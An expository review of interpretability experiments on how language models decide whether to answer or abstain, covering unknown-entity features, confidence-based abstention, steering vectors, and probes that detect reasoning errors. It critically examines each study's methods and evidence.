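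The top unknown-name feature, at layer 15 of 26, also responds to an invented player called Wilson Brown and to the altered film title "20 Angry Men". It was active on 53% of 283 songs released after the model's training data ended, while the known-name feature was active on 6%. The unknown-name feature is only a moderately good detector. Che and Li measured its AUROC on held-out names as 0.745, compared with 0.874 for the known-name feature.

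### Amplifying the feature and removing it

Ferrando and colleagues steered the model by adding a feature's direction at a strength of 400 to 550, about twice the length of the residual stream's own vector. They added it at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's turn. On 100 questions about unknown names, steering with the unknown-name feature raised refusals to almost 100%. Steering with the known-name feature lowered refusals only slightly, although in one example it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown.

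The replies to one question show how the model's behaviour changed as the steering got stronger. Asked where a player called Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model answered Berlin. At a strength of 200, it claimed to have no access to such information. At 500, it described him as a professional soccer player, which neither answers the question nor declines to. At 700, it asked for the correct spelling.

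They also removed the direction from the model's weights. For every matrix W that writes to the residual stream, they subtracted the part that lies along the feature's direction d, scaled to unit length:

W → W − W dᵀd

This edit stops every component from writing along d at any layer or token, and it sharply reduced refusals. It is better evidence than the steering that the model uses the direction, because it doesn't rely on an oversized change to the activations. But the edit covers the whole network, so it doesn't show that the signal at the name causes the refusals. In addition, random features were used as a control only for the steering, not for this edit.

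The unknown-name feature may work partly by reducing attention to the name. When a model recalls a fact, certain attention heads copy information from the name to the end of the prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, two of these heads, in layers 18 and 20, attend more to known names than to unknown ones. For the player Kawhi Leonard, they promote words such as "Clippers" and "NBA". Steering with the unknown-name feature reduced attention to the name even when the name was familiar. The reduction was significantly larger than with 9 of 10 random features, but in Gemma 2 9B it was significantly larger than with only 1 of 10.

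This could explain why a model fails to recall facts about an unfamiliar name, but not why it declines to answer. A model that retrieves nothing about a player could just as easily make up a birthplace, so some further step must lead it to say "I don't know".

### Declining by default

In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, declining to answer seems to be the default. Researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays and traced the features behind its apology. A group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology. Features that are active on any prompt in chat format keep this group on unless something suppresses it. Features for unfamiliar names, such as Batkin's, strengthen the group further. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress the group, and the model answers "Basketball".

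The interventions on Claude better support the claim that known-answer features lead the model to answer than the claim that unfamiliar-name features lead it to decline. Strengthening the known-answer features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, and weakening them on the Jordan question sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical". But strengthening the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question did not make the model decline. In Gemma, by contrast, the unknown-name feature had a large effect and the known-name feature a small one. The interventions on Claude also had to be large compared with the features' natural activity, which suggests that the researchers had found only part of the mechanism.

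The circuit can also let the model answer when it should decline. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some known-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. The model apparently treated the familiar name as a sign that it knew the answer.

Not every model declines by default. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B declined 147 of 784 factual questions. All 147 were about events after its training data ended, and nearly every such question named a year, so the date may have triggered the refusals more than any failure to recognise a name. Kazei concludes that answering is this model's default. The base version of Gemma 2 2B doesn't decline either. In a test described in the Effective Altruism Forum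 post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, its top guess for Michael Batkin's sport was golf. Models learn to decline during the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, so it is unsurprising that they differ.

### Perfect detection without a change in refusals

Galeone and colleagues compared 50 questions about invented things with 50 about real ones. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt separated the two sets perfectly from layer 5 onwards. Part of this separation may reflect spelling, because the length of the name's input vector, before any layer had run, was enough to classify 83% of cases correctly. An attention head in layer 9 also separated obscure real names from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993, so the signal isn't only about names that sound made up, though obscure names may have unusual spellings too.

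SAE feature F15356 at layer 22 was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones. Amplifying it by a factor of up to 50 didn't change any refusals, but the model no longer correctly answered two questions about real names. Switching off the 500 neurons that best separated invented from real names had no effect. Adding the difference between the average activations for invented and real names made the model decline less often, when it would be expected to decline more often.

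The one detection direction that worked was the average output vector of cautious first words, such as "Unfortunately" and "I", minus the average for confident ones, such as "The" and "Paris". Adding it in layers 20 to 25 cut fabricated answers from about 70% to about 40% and caused no refusals on the 50 real questions. Since the direction is built from opening words, this could be a label override that changes the outcome only on questions where the model was already close to declining.

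### What a cosine of 0.12 means

Galeone and colleagues built a refusal direction in the same way, from words such as "No" and "cannot" minus words such as "The" and "Yes". They then measured the cosine between the two directions:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine between the detection and refusal directions was 0.12, where 1 means that they point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. The angle between them is about 83 degrees, so a step of length 1 along the detection direction moves the activations only 0.12 along the refusal direction. Two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n in size, which is 1/48, or about 0.02, for Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. The measured value is about six times this chance level, but still very small.

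The cosine was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models, and in Gemma 2 2B it was almost identical before and after instruction tuning (0.1197 and 0.1200). Galeone and colleagues infer that pretraining creates the gap. The word lists suggest a duller explanation, because they overlap. Both directions add "I" and subtract "The", while "It" is added in one and subtracted in the other. Suppose that each word's vector has a part common to all words, which the subtraction cancels, and a part of its own, and that these individual parts are equally long and perpendicular to each other. The detection lists have five words each and the refusal lists four, so

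cos = [(1 + 1 − 1) / (5 × 4)] / [√(10/25) × √(8/16)] = 0.05 / 0.447 ≈ 0.11

Under these assumptions, the overlap alone would give almost exactly the measured value, however the model handles unfamiliar names. Real word vectors aren't perpendicular, so the close match is partly luck. But every model got the same lists, so the agreement between models is much less informative. A second comparison avoids this problem by taking the detection direction from activations instead of words. The cosine between that direction and the refusal direction was −0.06.

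Galeone and colleagues say the cosine does not predict whether a behaviour can be steered. For contrast, they studied whether Gemma wraps JSON, a data format, in code-block markers. A single direction both detects and eliminates this behaviour, so the cosine is trivially 1. When they built the detection direction independently, the cosine was near chance for this behaviour too, although it is easy to steer. There is also no single detection direction to measure, since two directions that each separate invented from real names almost perfectly have a cosine of only 0.11 with each other. Llama-3.2-1B, with a cosine of 0.20, declined every question about an invented name.

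They propose a different test, which is whether the direction that steers a behaviour also detects it. The direction for the code-block markers does, with an AUROC near 1, but the refusal direction reaches only about 0.7 for invented names.

Kazei's experiments on Qwen3-1.7B also show that two directions with a low cosine similarity can both steer the model. A probe direction and an SAE feature had a cosine of 0.25, yet each, when applied strongly enough, made the model open with refusal wording on all 30 questions it had been answering wrongly. The model went on to decline in only about a third of those replies.

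To bridge the gap, Galeone and colleagues rotated the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction:

d_rot = 0.966 d_detect + 0.259 d_⊥

Here d_⊥ is the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to the detection direction, scaled to unit length. The rotation keeps most of the detection direction but raises its cosine with the refusal direction from 0.12 to 0.37. On 30 questions about obviously invented names, steering with the rotated direction raised the refusal rate from 40% to 73%. On 30 subtler questions, such as who signed the Treaty of Valmora, the rate rose from 13% to 60%. The model wrongly refused only 1 of 55 real questions.

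These gains are relative to no steering, so they don't show that the rotation helped. The only direct comparison used 20 invented names. The model declined 60% of questions about them without steering, 85% with the original detection direction and 90% with the rotated one, a difference of one refusal between the two directions.

### Do the two experiments disagree?

Galeone and colleagues do not cite the earlier work and did not set out to replicate it. The two experiments use the same model but differ in nearly everything else.

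| | Ferrando and colleagues | Galeone and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar names | Real but unknown to the model | Invented |
| Layer of the feature | 15 | 22 |
| Tokens edited | End of the name, end of the prompt | Not stated |
| Strength | 400–550 | Up to 50 times the feature's activation |
| Measure of refusal | Matches with stock phrases | Not stated |
| Effect | Almost every question declined | No change |

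The way refusals were counted can't account for the difference. Che and Li repeated Ferrando and colleagues' steering on 400 questions, at a strength of 400. They used a language model to identify refusals and checked its judgments against human labels. Refusals rose from 33.0% to 79.0% with steering. The original method, which matched stock phrases, would have put the second figure at 92.3%, so it exaggerated the effect.

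Strength is hard to compare because Galeone and colleagues don't report F15356's initial activation. If it was 15, which would be high but natural for the layer-15 feature, multiplying it by 50 adds 735 along the feature's direction, well above 400. If it was 2, the same multiplication adds only 98.

The effect of steering depends on which tokens are steered. Che and Li set the layer-15 feature to the value reached in the published steering, but only at the last token of the name. Refusals rose by 12 percentage points, compared with 46 when the steering continued to the end of the prompt. The two tests used different questions from the same pool, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the published effect depends on tokens after the name. Amplifying F15356 may have left the end of the prompt untouched, because the feature responds to unrecognised names and multiplying its activation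 changes nothing where it is inactive.

The later layer would make this worse. The heads in layers 18 and 20 that fetch facts from the name have already run by layer 22, so editing the name there can't change what they retrieve. Late edits can still produce refusals if they target the right token. At layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, Kazei steered the last token of the prompt along a direction that separates upcoming refusals from wrong answers. At doses smaller than the activation's length, this turned 30% to 40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions. However, that direction relates to the upcoming refusal rather than to the unfamiliar name.

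The most likely explanation is that F15356 was amplified too late and at the wrong tokens, although the feature may instead have no influence on refusals. The results are compatible in either case, because one feature can steer a behaviour while another does not. But the earlier result contradicts the broader claim by Galeone and colleagues that only directions built from output words have causal effects.

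### Whether the model normally uses the signal

Neither experiment shows that an unfamiliar name makes Gemma decline in ordinary use. When Che and Li kept the layer-15 feature within its natural range, refusals rose by only 1.5 points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2), which is the weak effect mentioned earlier. They also paired known and unknown names and swapped the feature's values between them. Without any edit, Gemma declined 28 points more often for the unknown names. Giving the known names the feature values of the unknown ones reproduced 12% of that difference, and the reverse swap removed 7%, but the intervals for both estimates include zero.

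A second test used two names for the same thing, one more common than the other, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation BFP4F. Gemma answered correctly 11.2 percentage points more often with the common name. Copying the entire activation from the common name to the rare one recovered 10.6 of those points, but copying only the known-name feature recovered none. The activation at the name therefore carries information that improves the answer, but that information isn't in the known-name feature.

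A broader representation has a larger effect on refusals. Che and Li subtracted the average activation for known names from the average for unknown ones, which gives a direction that can combine many features. In Gemma, giving unknown names the known names' values along this direction removed 61% of the difference in refusals, and giving known names the unknown names' values reproduced 27% of it. This is the best evidence that Gemma uses unfamiliarity when it declines. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same swaps removed 7% and reproduced 89%, so the signal is nearly enough to cause refusals in that model, but other signals can cause them when it is removed.

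There is little evidence from larger models. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino found a similar feature in Qwen3.6-27B that separates known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.814. Che and Li report that steering this feature alone did not improve the model's calibration, and that ablating several features together increased hallucination.

### A replication that would decide

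Che and Li cite both experiments but did not test F15356. A decisive replication would use the same judge for refusals and one set of questions, half about obscure real names and half about invented ones. It would add each feature's direction only at the name, only at the end of the prompt, and at both, in layer 15 and in layer 22. It would also set the strength relative to the activation's norm at each token and test random features at the same strengths.

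If F15356 produced refusals when the edit extended to the end of the prompt, token position would explain the original null result. If both features worked in layer 15 and neither worked in layer 22, the layer would explain that result. If only the layer-15 feature worked, wherever the researchers added it, the features themselves would differ in their effects, and F15356 would be a detector with little influence on refusals. A direction can mean something different in another layer, so a feature's failure after being moved between layers would be weaker evidence than its success. Swapping natural values of F15356 between matched names would then test whether the model ordinarily uses the feature.

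## Does a model's internal confidence decide whether it answers?

An unfamiliar name can lower a model's confidence in its answer, but its confidence can also be low when it recognises everything in the question and can't settle which of several answers is right. A model that used its confidence to decide whether to answer would do so when that confidence was above some threshold and abstain otherwise. An experimenter can try to change either the confidence or the threshold.

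Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tried to change both in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Their four-phase experiment used 1,000 factual questions, each with the right answer and three wrong ones of decreasing plausibility. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained only 4% of the time, so the results describe models that abstain when given the option.

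### Confidence before the model can abstain

In Phase 1, the models had to pick one of the four options, and the researchers recorded the probability each model gave to its choice. These probabilities were too high, so the researchers divided the logits by a constant (4.1 for GPT-4o), which they chose on separate questions so that the probabilities matched the model's accuracy.

Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option and advised the model to play safe, although every question had a correct option. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions. It got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question.

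The researchers then predicted abstention in Phase 2 from confidence in Phase 1, when the model could not yet abstain. They used a logistic model:

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

z = β₀ + β₁ · confidence + β₂ · difficulty + …

Difficulty is the share of 20 GPT-4o runs, with the options shuffled, that answered the question correctly, so a high value means an easy question. The fullest version also includes how closely Wikipedia articles match the question, and ten numbers that summarise the question's topic and wording.

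For a question that is average in every other respect, the coefficients of the fullest version for GPT-4o reduce to

z = 4.03 − 5.26 · confidence

When GPT-4o's confidence is 0.80, z is −0.18 and the predicted chance of abstaining is 46%. When its confidence is 0.50, z is 1.40 and the chance is 80%. The chance is 50% at a confidence of 4.03 / 5.26, or about 0.77, which Kumaran and colleagues call the model's implicit threshold.

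That figure is less secure than it looks, because when confidence is the only predictor, the fitted curve crosses one half at 0.56, and a model with a confidence of 0.80 abstains only 24% of the time. The gap is surprisingly wide given that the extra predictors improve the fit only a little. Confidence was by far the best single predictor of abstention, but even the fit with the most predictors left most of the variation in GPT-4o's choices unexplained.

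In Phase 4, the prompt gave an explicit threshold, instructing the model to silently estimate how likely its answer was to be right and to abstain if the estimate was below T%. The researchers varied T from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. As T rose, the models abstained more, and their Phase 1 confidence still helped predict when they would abstain.

| Model | Abstention in Phase 2 | Implicit threshold | Weight of own confidence in Phase 4 |
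|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% | 1.80 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38% | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74% | 1.05 |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 68% | 1.49 |

The last column shows how many points of the instructed threshold one point of the model's confidence offsets. A model that compared the two numbers directly would score 1. With the original instructions, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold T reached 80, so the researchers generated 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100.

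The Phase 4 experiment on the threshold shows that instructions can change how cautious a model is. It doesn't manipulate the model's confidence, so the evidence about confidence in Phases 1, 2 and 4 is all correlational.

Another correlation suggests that the probability of the chosen option does not fully account for abstention. In a separate pass, each model saw its Phase 1 answer and rated it on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". GPT-4o's ratings barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.55 compared with 0.75 for the corrected probabilities. Yet in all four models, adding the ratings to the logistic model that already included those probabilities improved the prediction of abstention.

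### Steering Gemma towards answering

In Phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They built a steering vector from Phase 2 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. For each one, they computed a margin:

margin = probability of the best answer − probability of abstaining

They averaged the activations at the prompt's last token over 25 high-margin questions and subtracted the average over 25 low-margin questions. Both groups contained a similar mix of options 1 to 4, so the resulting vector shouldn't favour any one option. They scaled it to 3% of the residual stream's length and multiplied it by factors from 0.5 to 2.

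On 500 held-out questions, Gemma abstained about 28% of the time without steering. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, it abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest steering towards low confidence and on 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. The effect peaked at layer 31, halfway through the network. The steering vectors were small compared with those Ferrando and colleagues used for unfamiliar names, which were about twice the length of the residual stream vector.

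The steering changed how often Gemma abstained much more than it changed which questions it abstained on. When steering left Gemma answering only a third of the questions, 59.2% of its answers were right, compared with 53.7% when it answered nearly all of them. If steering had made Gemma abstain at random, its accuracy would have stayed the same. But Gemma's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right (AUROC 0.63), so even a vector that worked purely through confidence couldn't have made it very selective.

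### What the mediation analysis measures

The vector could raise Gemma's confidence or lower the confidence at which it answers. A mediation analysis is meant to divide an effect between such routes. It multiplies the estimated effect of steering on an intermediate quantity by the estimated effect of that quantity on the outcome.

The first intermediate quantity was the change in the margin, which the researchers interpret as a shift in confidence. The second was the change in the decision rule, which is how likely Gemma was to abstain at a given level of confidence in its best answer. The effects below are in log-odds, the logarithm of P / (1 − P), per unit of steering strength.

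| Route | Effect on abstention | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Total | −0.82 | 100% |
| Shifted confidence | −0.55 | 67.1% |
| Changed decision rule | −0.22 | 26.2% |
| Neither | −0.32 | 39% |

The shares add up to about 132%. Kumaran and colleagues explain that the parts need not sum to the total on this scale, so 67.1% is not a fraction of a fixed total.

A more serious problem is that the first quantity, the margin, is almost the same thing as the outcome. Gemma always picked its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the margin was negative, meaning that abstaining was more probable than any answer. The analysis therefore tests whether changes in the margin explain changes in its sign, which they have to, whatever the steering does inside the model.

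An intervention that only adds a constant to the abstention option's logit is a label override. For example, suppose one adds 0.8 to that logit, starting from Gemma's average unsteered probabilities of 0.37 for the best answer and 0.25 for abstaining.

| | Best answer | Other three answers | Abstain | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.25 | +0.12 |
| After | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.43 | −0.14 |

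The model now abstains, and the margin has fallen by 0.26. This would count as a shift in confidence in the mediation analysis, although the relative scores of the four answers haven't changed. The researchers also observed that confidence in the best answer fell when confidence in abstaining rose (a correlation of −0.89). They took this as a sign of coherent redistribution, but an override would produce much the same pattern because the five probabilities have to sum to 1.

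An override is a real possibility because the two groups used to build the vector also differed in their average probability of abstaining, which was 0.12 in the high-margin group and 0.27 in the low-margin group. The difference between the groups could therefore include a direction that simply lowers the score of "5", the number of the abstention option.

The supplement does not remove this objection, because its controls for the steering experiment concern question difficulty. With difficulty included, the share attributed to confidence was 71.0%, or 70.5% with a difficulty score based on Gemma's own answers. This rules out easy questions as the cause of the result, but a vector that changed the logit of "5" by a constant amount would pass the same test. The researchers don't report steering with a random vector, giving the abstention option a different number, or comparing the vector with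 a direct change to the logit of "5".

One result in the supplement suggests that abstention reflects more than a preference for "5". Gemma's activations in Phase 1, at the last token before the answer, predicted whether it would abstain in Phase 2. They still separated the two outcomes with an AUROC of 0.77 after the researchers controlled for both measures of confidence, and 0.75 after they also controlled for difficulty and wording. The Phase 1 prompts had no fifth option, so this signal can't be a preference for it. It may reflect how plausible the four options look, since the equivalent signal was much weaker before Gemma had read them.

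Kumaran and colleagues didn't steer with this signal, which would be the natural next experiment. It would build a steering vector from confident and unconfident answers in Phase 1, then test it with the abstention option numbered differently from one question to the next. If the vector still controlled abstention, it could not be acting on a fixed label.

### Steering compared with a plain push on the label

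*Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) includes the comparison missing from the Gemma experiment. It studies LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, a model that takes images and text. The researchers looked for SAE features that were more active when the model correctly chose "Unanswerable" than when it correctly answered. They placed that option in a random position each time so the features couldn't simply encode one letter. Their method strengthens three features linked to abstaining and weakens three linked to answering, editing only the prompt's activations. A gate makes the edit stronger when the abstention features are already active.

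They compared this with adding a constant to the logit of the abstention option and with steering along a direction in the ordinary activations. The first two result columns come from UNK-VQA, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions about images. The other three come from MM-UPD, which pairs each solvable problem with an unsolvable one and gives credit only if the model handles both correctly.

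| Method | Answerable, correct | Unanswerable, abstained | Right answer missing | Options don't fit question | Question doesn't fit image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 37.5% | 33.2% | 24.6% | 37.2% | 53.4% |
| Push on the abstention logit | 31.2% | 43.3% | 37.5% | 43.5% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary steering | 33.1% | 45.2% | 25.9% | 40.0% | 54.8% |
| SAE steering | 31.5% | 50.3% | 30.2% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

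The clearest comparison is on UNK-VQA. The model's accuracy on answerable questions was almost the same with SAE steering as with the logit push, but its abstention rate on unanswerable questions was 7 percentage points higher with SAE steering. A uniform push towards abstention can't explain that difference. But the gate may explain some of it, because it steers more on questions where the model already shows signs of abstaining. A logit push with the same gate would be a fairer comparison.

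The largest gap in the table, 57.6% against 39.6% when the question doesn't fit the image, is probably misleading. On this test, the logit push reduced correct abstention from 78.1% to 59.3% and slightly reduced accuracy on the solvable problems. Raising the abstention option's score shouldn't reduce abstention, and lowering it shouldn't make the model miss problems it had solved, so the push may have been applied to the wrong option.

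SAE steering did worse than the logit push when the right answer was missing from the options. Hasanov and colleagues suggest that the features mainly capture mismatches, such as one between a question and an image. When only the right answer is missing, the question still matches the image, and the model has to check each option. If they are right, LLaVA has several signals for different reasons to abstain rather than a single level of confidence.

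### Separate signals for separate doubts

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish such reasons for doubt. They built separate directions for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty in three reasoning models, including Qwen3.5-27B.

They built the directions from words instead of example prompts. For each of four kinds of uncertainty, they collected words that express it and words that express the corresponding certainty. They then estimated how a small change in a middle layer affects each word's output score, averaged over many prompts, and used this estimate to find the change that most raises the score. The direction for each kind of uncertainty is the average change for its uncertainty words minus the average change for its certainty words. Finally, they adjusted the four directions to be perpendicular to one another.

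Because of the last step, the right angles between the directions are not evidence that the model represents the four kinds of uncertainty separately. Better evidence comes from an earlier test, in which Braun and colleagues compared activations on pairs of prompts that differed in one kind of uncertainty. They translated the differences into words with the same averaged mapping. Conflicting evidence gave "controversial" and "contentious", while missing information gave "cannot" and "unable".

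The directions also respond to realistic prompts. In one, an installation manual specified 40 Nm for some bolts and a service bulletin from the same month specified 55 Nm. Qwen recommended 55 Nm on the grounds that a bulletin supersedes a manual. The researchers wrote this prompt to raise the reading for conflicting evidence, and they show how the reading varied over the reply. The example doesn't show whether the signal contributed to Qwen's decision to follow the bulletin.

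To test for causal effects, the researchers added one direction at a time to the prompt's activations in 23 consecutive layers of Qwen. They report that the model became hesitant even on simple questions. Each addition was between 3% and 17% of the activation's length. Even at 4%, 23 additions in the same direction would add up to nearly the activation's full length.

This shows that the directions can change what Qwen writes. But the researchers chose the directions because they raise the scores of words that express doubt, so any such vector should produce more expressions of doubt. They illustrate the effect with sample replies and don't report how often Qwen abstained on answerable and unanswerable questions. A stronger test would remove the conflicting-evidence direction on prompts like the one about the bolts and check whether Qwen still identified the two figures and chose between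 them for the same reason.

*Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) also studied ambiguity, at the level of single units. It compared vague questions, such as who was president in 1989, with versions that named the country. Probes on activations averaged over the whole prompt told the two apart more than 90% of the time. Most of the signal seemed to lie in one coordinate of the activations in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, and in three in Llama 3.1 8B. The same coordinates ranked highest in two datasets.

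That sparseness might only reflect prompt length. Clearer versions of a question tend to be longer, and averaging over tokens can turn length into a strong signal. Suppose one coordinate is 300 at the first token of every prompt and nearly zero elsewhere. Its average is about 30 for a 10-token prompt and 25 for a 12-token prompt. A probe could then identify the longer version from this coordinate alone, without detecting ambiguity. Language models do have a few coordinates with very large values at the first token, so the probes need testing on vague and clear questions of equal length.

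Zhang and colleagues then steered the models on 500 ambiguous questions that each model had answered directly. In one dataset, changing only the selected coordinates made Llama abstain or ask for clarification on 52.0% of the questions, Mistral on 18.0%, and Gemma on 13.2%. Reversing the vector made Llama answer 56.2% of the ambiguous questions on which it had previously abstained.

The steering vector, however, contrasts ambiguous questions on which the model had abstained with clear questions that it had answered. The researchers also added a phrase to each prompt to reinforce the desired style of reply. The vector therefore reflects how the model will reply as well as whether the question is ambiguous. The researchers tested the steering only on ambiguous questions. They checked that a classifier would rarely mistake clear questions for ambiguous ones, but they didn't test how steering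 would affect the model's replies to clear questions. As with the contradiction vector in Llama-3.2-1B, testing steering only where the desired reply is already known can hide whether the vector simply pushes the model towards that reply.

### The same steering under two prompts

The experiments so far used one prompt at a time. In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) steered models under two prompts and found that a steering vector's effect can depend heavily on the instructions.

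The benchmark contains 1,404 pairs of simulated physics scenes. In one kind of pair, both videos show the same event, but a wall hides the outcome in the second. In another kind, the second video stops before the outcome of a chaotic process, such as a die tumbling. The remaining pairs keep the video and replace the question with one that has no answer. The model should answer the first item of each pair and abstain on the second. The standard prompt doesn't mention abstention, while the guided prompt tells the model to say "I don't know" if the evidence is insufficient.

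Probes on Qwen3-VL-8B that were trained on one kind of scene and tested on another distinguished answerable from unanswerable items with an AUROC of up to 0.91. They did nearly as well on items that the model had answered when it should have abstained. The best-scoring probe was trained on items with hidden outcomes and tested on unanswerable questions about fully visible videos, so it can't have been detecting the wall that hid the outcomes.

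The researchers took the average difference in activations between unanswerable and answerable items in one set and added it at a single layer (20 in Qwen, 35 in Gemma and 28 in LLaVA) while the model processed another set. They then measured how often the model abstained on answerable items. Abstaining on these items is a mistake, but an expected one if the model uses the added difference as a signal that evidence is missing.

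| Model | Standard prompt | Guided prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% → 1% | 11% → 54% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 3% → 17% | 25% → 39% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 13% → 50% | 16% → 50% |

The length of the vectors alone can't explain these changes. Under the guided prompt, vectors from hidden outcomes and related items raised Qwen's abstention rate to 75% on other kinds of scene, while vectors of the same length from the chaotic scenes raised it only to 15%.

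Pramono and colleagues conclude that the standard prompt acts as a gate in Qwen, preventing the signal from producing abstention, while the guided prompt lets it through. The signal is present under both prompts, since directions taken under the standard prompt worked almost as well (54%) as those taken under the guided one (60%). The researchers describe the gate as partial in Gemma and absent in LLaVA.

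A simpler explanation is that the guided prompt only moves the model closer to abstaining, and that steering gives the same push under both prompts. Under the guided prompt, steering raises the abstention rate from 11% to 54%, an increase of 2.25 in log-odds. If Qwen's true rate under the standard prompt was 0.1%, which would round to zero, the same increase would bring it to 0.9%, which would round to the observed 1%. The difference could therefore come entirely from the starting point, without any gate, because a push that flips many close decisions will flip very few that are far from the threshold.

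Results from the other models favour this account. In Gemma, the log-odds changed by 1.9 under the standard prompt and 0.7 under the guided one, whereas a gate would produce the opposite pattern. In LLaVA, the changes were similar, at 1.9 and 1.7.

The researchers also subtracted the vector on unanswerable items, which reduced abstention in Qwen from 10% to 4% under the standard prompt and from 67% to 32% under the guided one. They take this as a sign that the gate blocks only increases in abstention. But abstention had room to fall under both prompts, and the changes in log-odds, 1.0 and 1.5, are again fairly close.

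Adding the vector to the unanswerable items under the standard prompt, instead of subtracting it, would distinguish the two accounts. Qwen abstained on 10% of these items, close to the 11% of answerable items it abstained on under the guided prompt, so the two tests would start from similar rates. If abstention stayed near 10%, that would be good evidence for a gate. If it rose to around 50%, the prompt would only be setting the threshold.

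A prompt that lowers the threshold for abstaining helps only if the model's signal separates the cases where it should abstain from those where it should answer. On the full benchmark, the guided prompt raised Qwen3-VL-8B's correct abstentions from 28% to 39%, but its mistaken ones rose from 1.1% to 8.9%, so the gap between the two barely widened. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, correct abstentions rose from 30% to 83%, while mistaken ones rose only from 1.5% to 4.2%. Gemini's signal evidently separated most of these cases, but without the guided prompt the model often answered when it should have abstained.

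The effect of steering on Gemma 3 27B's answers also depends on how often the model abstains without it. Kumaran and colleagues used a prompt that offered abstention and recommended caution, and the model abstained on more than a quarter of the questions before they steered it. Under a prompt that made abstention rare, the same vector could have the same effect on the model's scores but change very few of its answers.

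## Can a signal that predicts reasoning errors be used to correct them?

Models also make mistakes in the reasoning they write out before an answer. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-3B had to calculate how much milk 52 cows produce in a week at 5 litres each per day. The model correctly wrote that they produce 260 litres a day, but then multiplied by 30 instead of 7. When asked, it rated its confidence 5 out of 5, yet a probe on its activations estimated a 93% chance that the written solution was wrong.

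A model's activations can distinguish a wrong reasoning trace from a correct one. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using this signal to correct errors. All four failed, and they conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". That phrase combines the claim that the signal has no influence on what the model writes with the claim that changing the signal can't make a wrong answer right. A signal could influence the output and still be useless for correction, because an edit can change many answers without improving them.

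### What the error probe detects

Yuan and colleagues gave nine open models 100 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500. They trained a probe on the residual stream at the last token of each trace to predict whether the final answer was wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, the AUROC was about 0.95, both in cross-validation and on 200 new problems. Across the nine models, the cross-validated AUROC ranged from 0.67 in Qwen2.5-7B to 0.98 in Qwen2.5-72B. They also tested probes on new problems for five of the models, where the AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.96 and exceeded 0.9 only in Qwen2.5-3B.

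The figure for the largest model may be inflated. That model solved only 33% of the problems, compared with 62% for the 7-billion-parameter version. The researchers list a limit of 512 tokens per trace, which could explain the lower score. A solution that hits the limit ends mid-sentence and counts as wrong, and a probe on its last token could easily detect the cutoff.

The signal appears early in the trace. Using only the first step of each trace in Qwen2.5-3B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.79 (95% interval 0.63 to 0.84, from 89 traces), compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used the words of the same step. The model's stated confidence differed little between wrong and correct traces, averaging 4.55 out of 5 on wrong ones and 4.87 on correct ones.

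Yuan and colleagues describe this as concealment, but there are simpler explanations. The activations at the end of the first step also carry information about the question, which the text classifier never received. Harder questions produce more errors, so the first-step result could largely reflect how hard the question is. The researchers did compare right and wrong traces of the same problem, and in Qwen2.5-3B the wrong ones had higher error scores on average (0.48 versus 0.28). But that comparison used whole traces, so it doesn't rule out this explanation for the first step. By the end of a trace, the error may be visible in the text, as it is in the milk problem, and the probe may then reflect ordinary processing of a visible mistake.

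### Four attempts at correction

The first attempt was to steer away from the probe's direction while the model generated its solution:

h′ = h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ

Here ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to unit length. Setting α to 1 ablates the component along ŵ, and a higher α reverses it. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was 53% without steering, 55% to 56% at strengths from 0.5 to 5, and 47% at a strength of 8. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was 60% without steering, 60% to 62% at the lower strengths, and 64% at 8.

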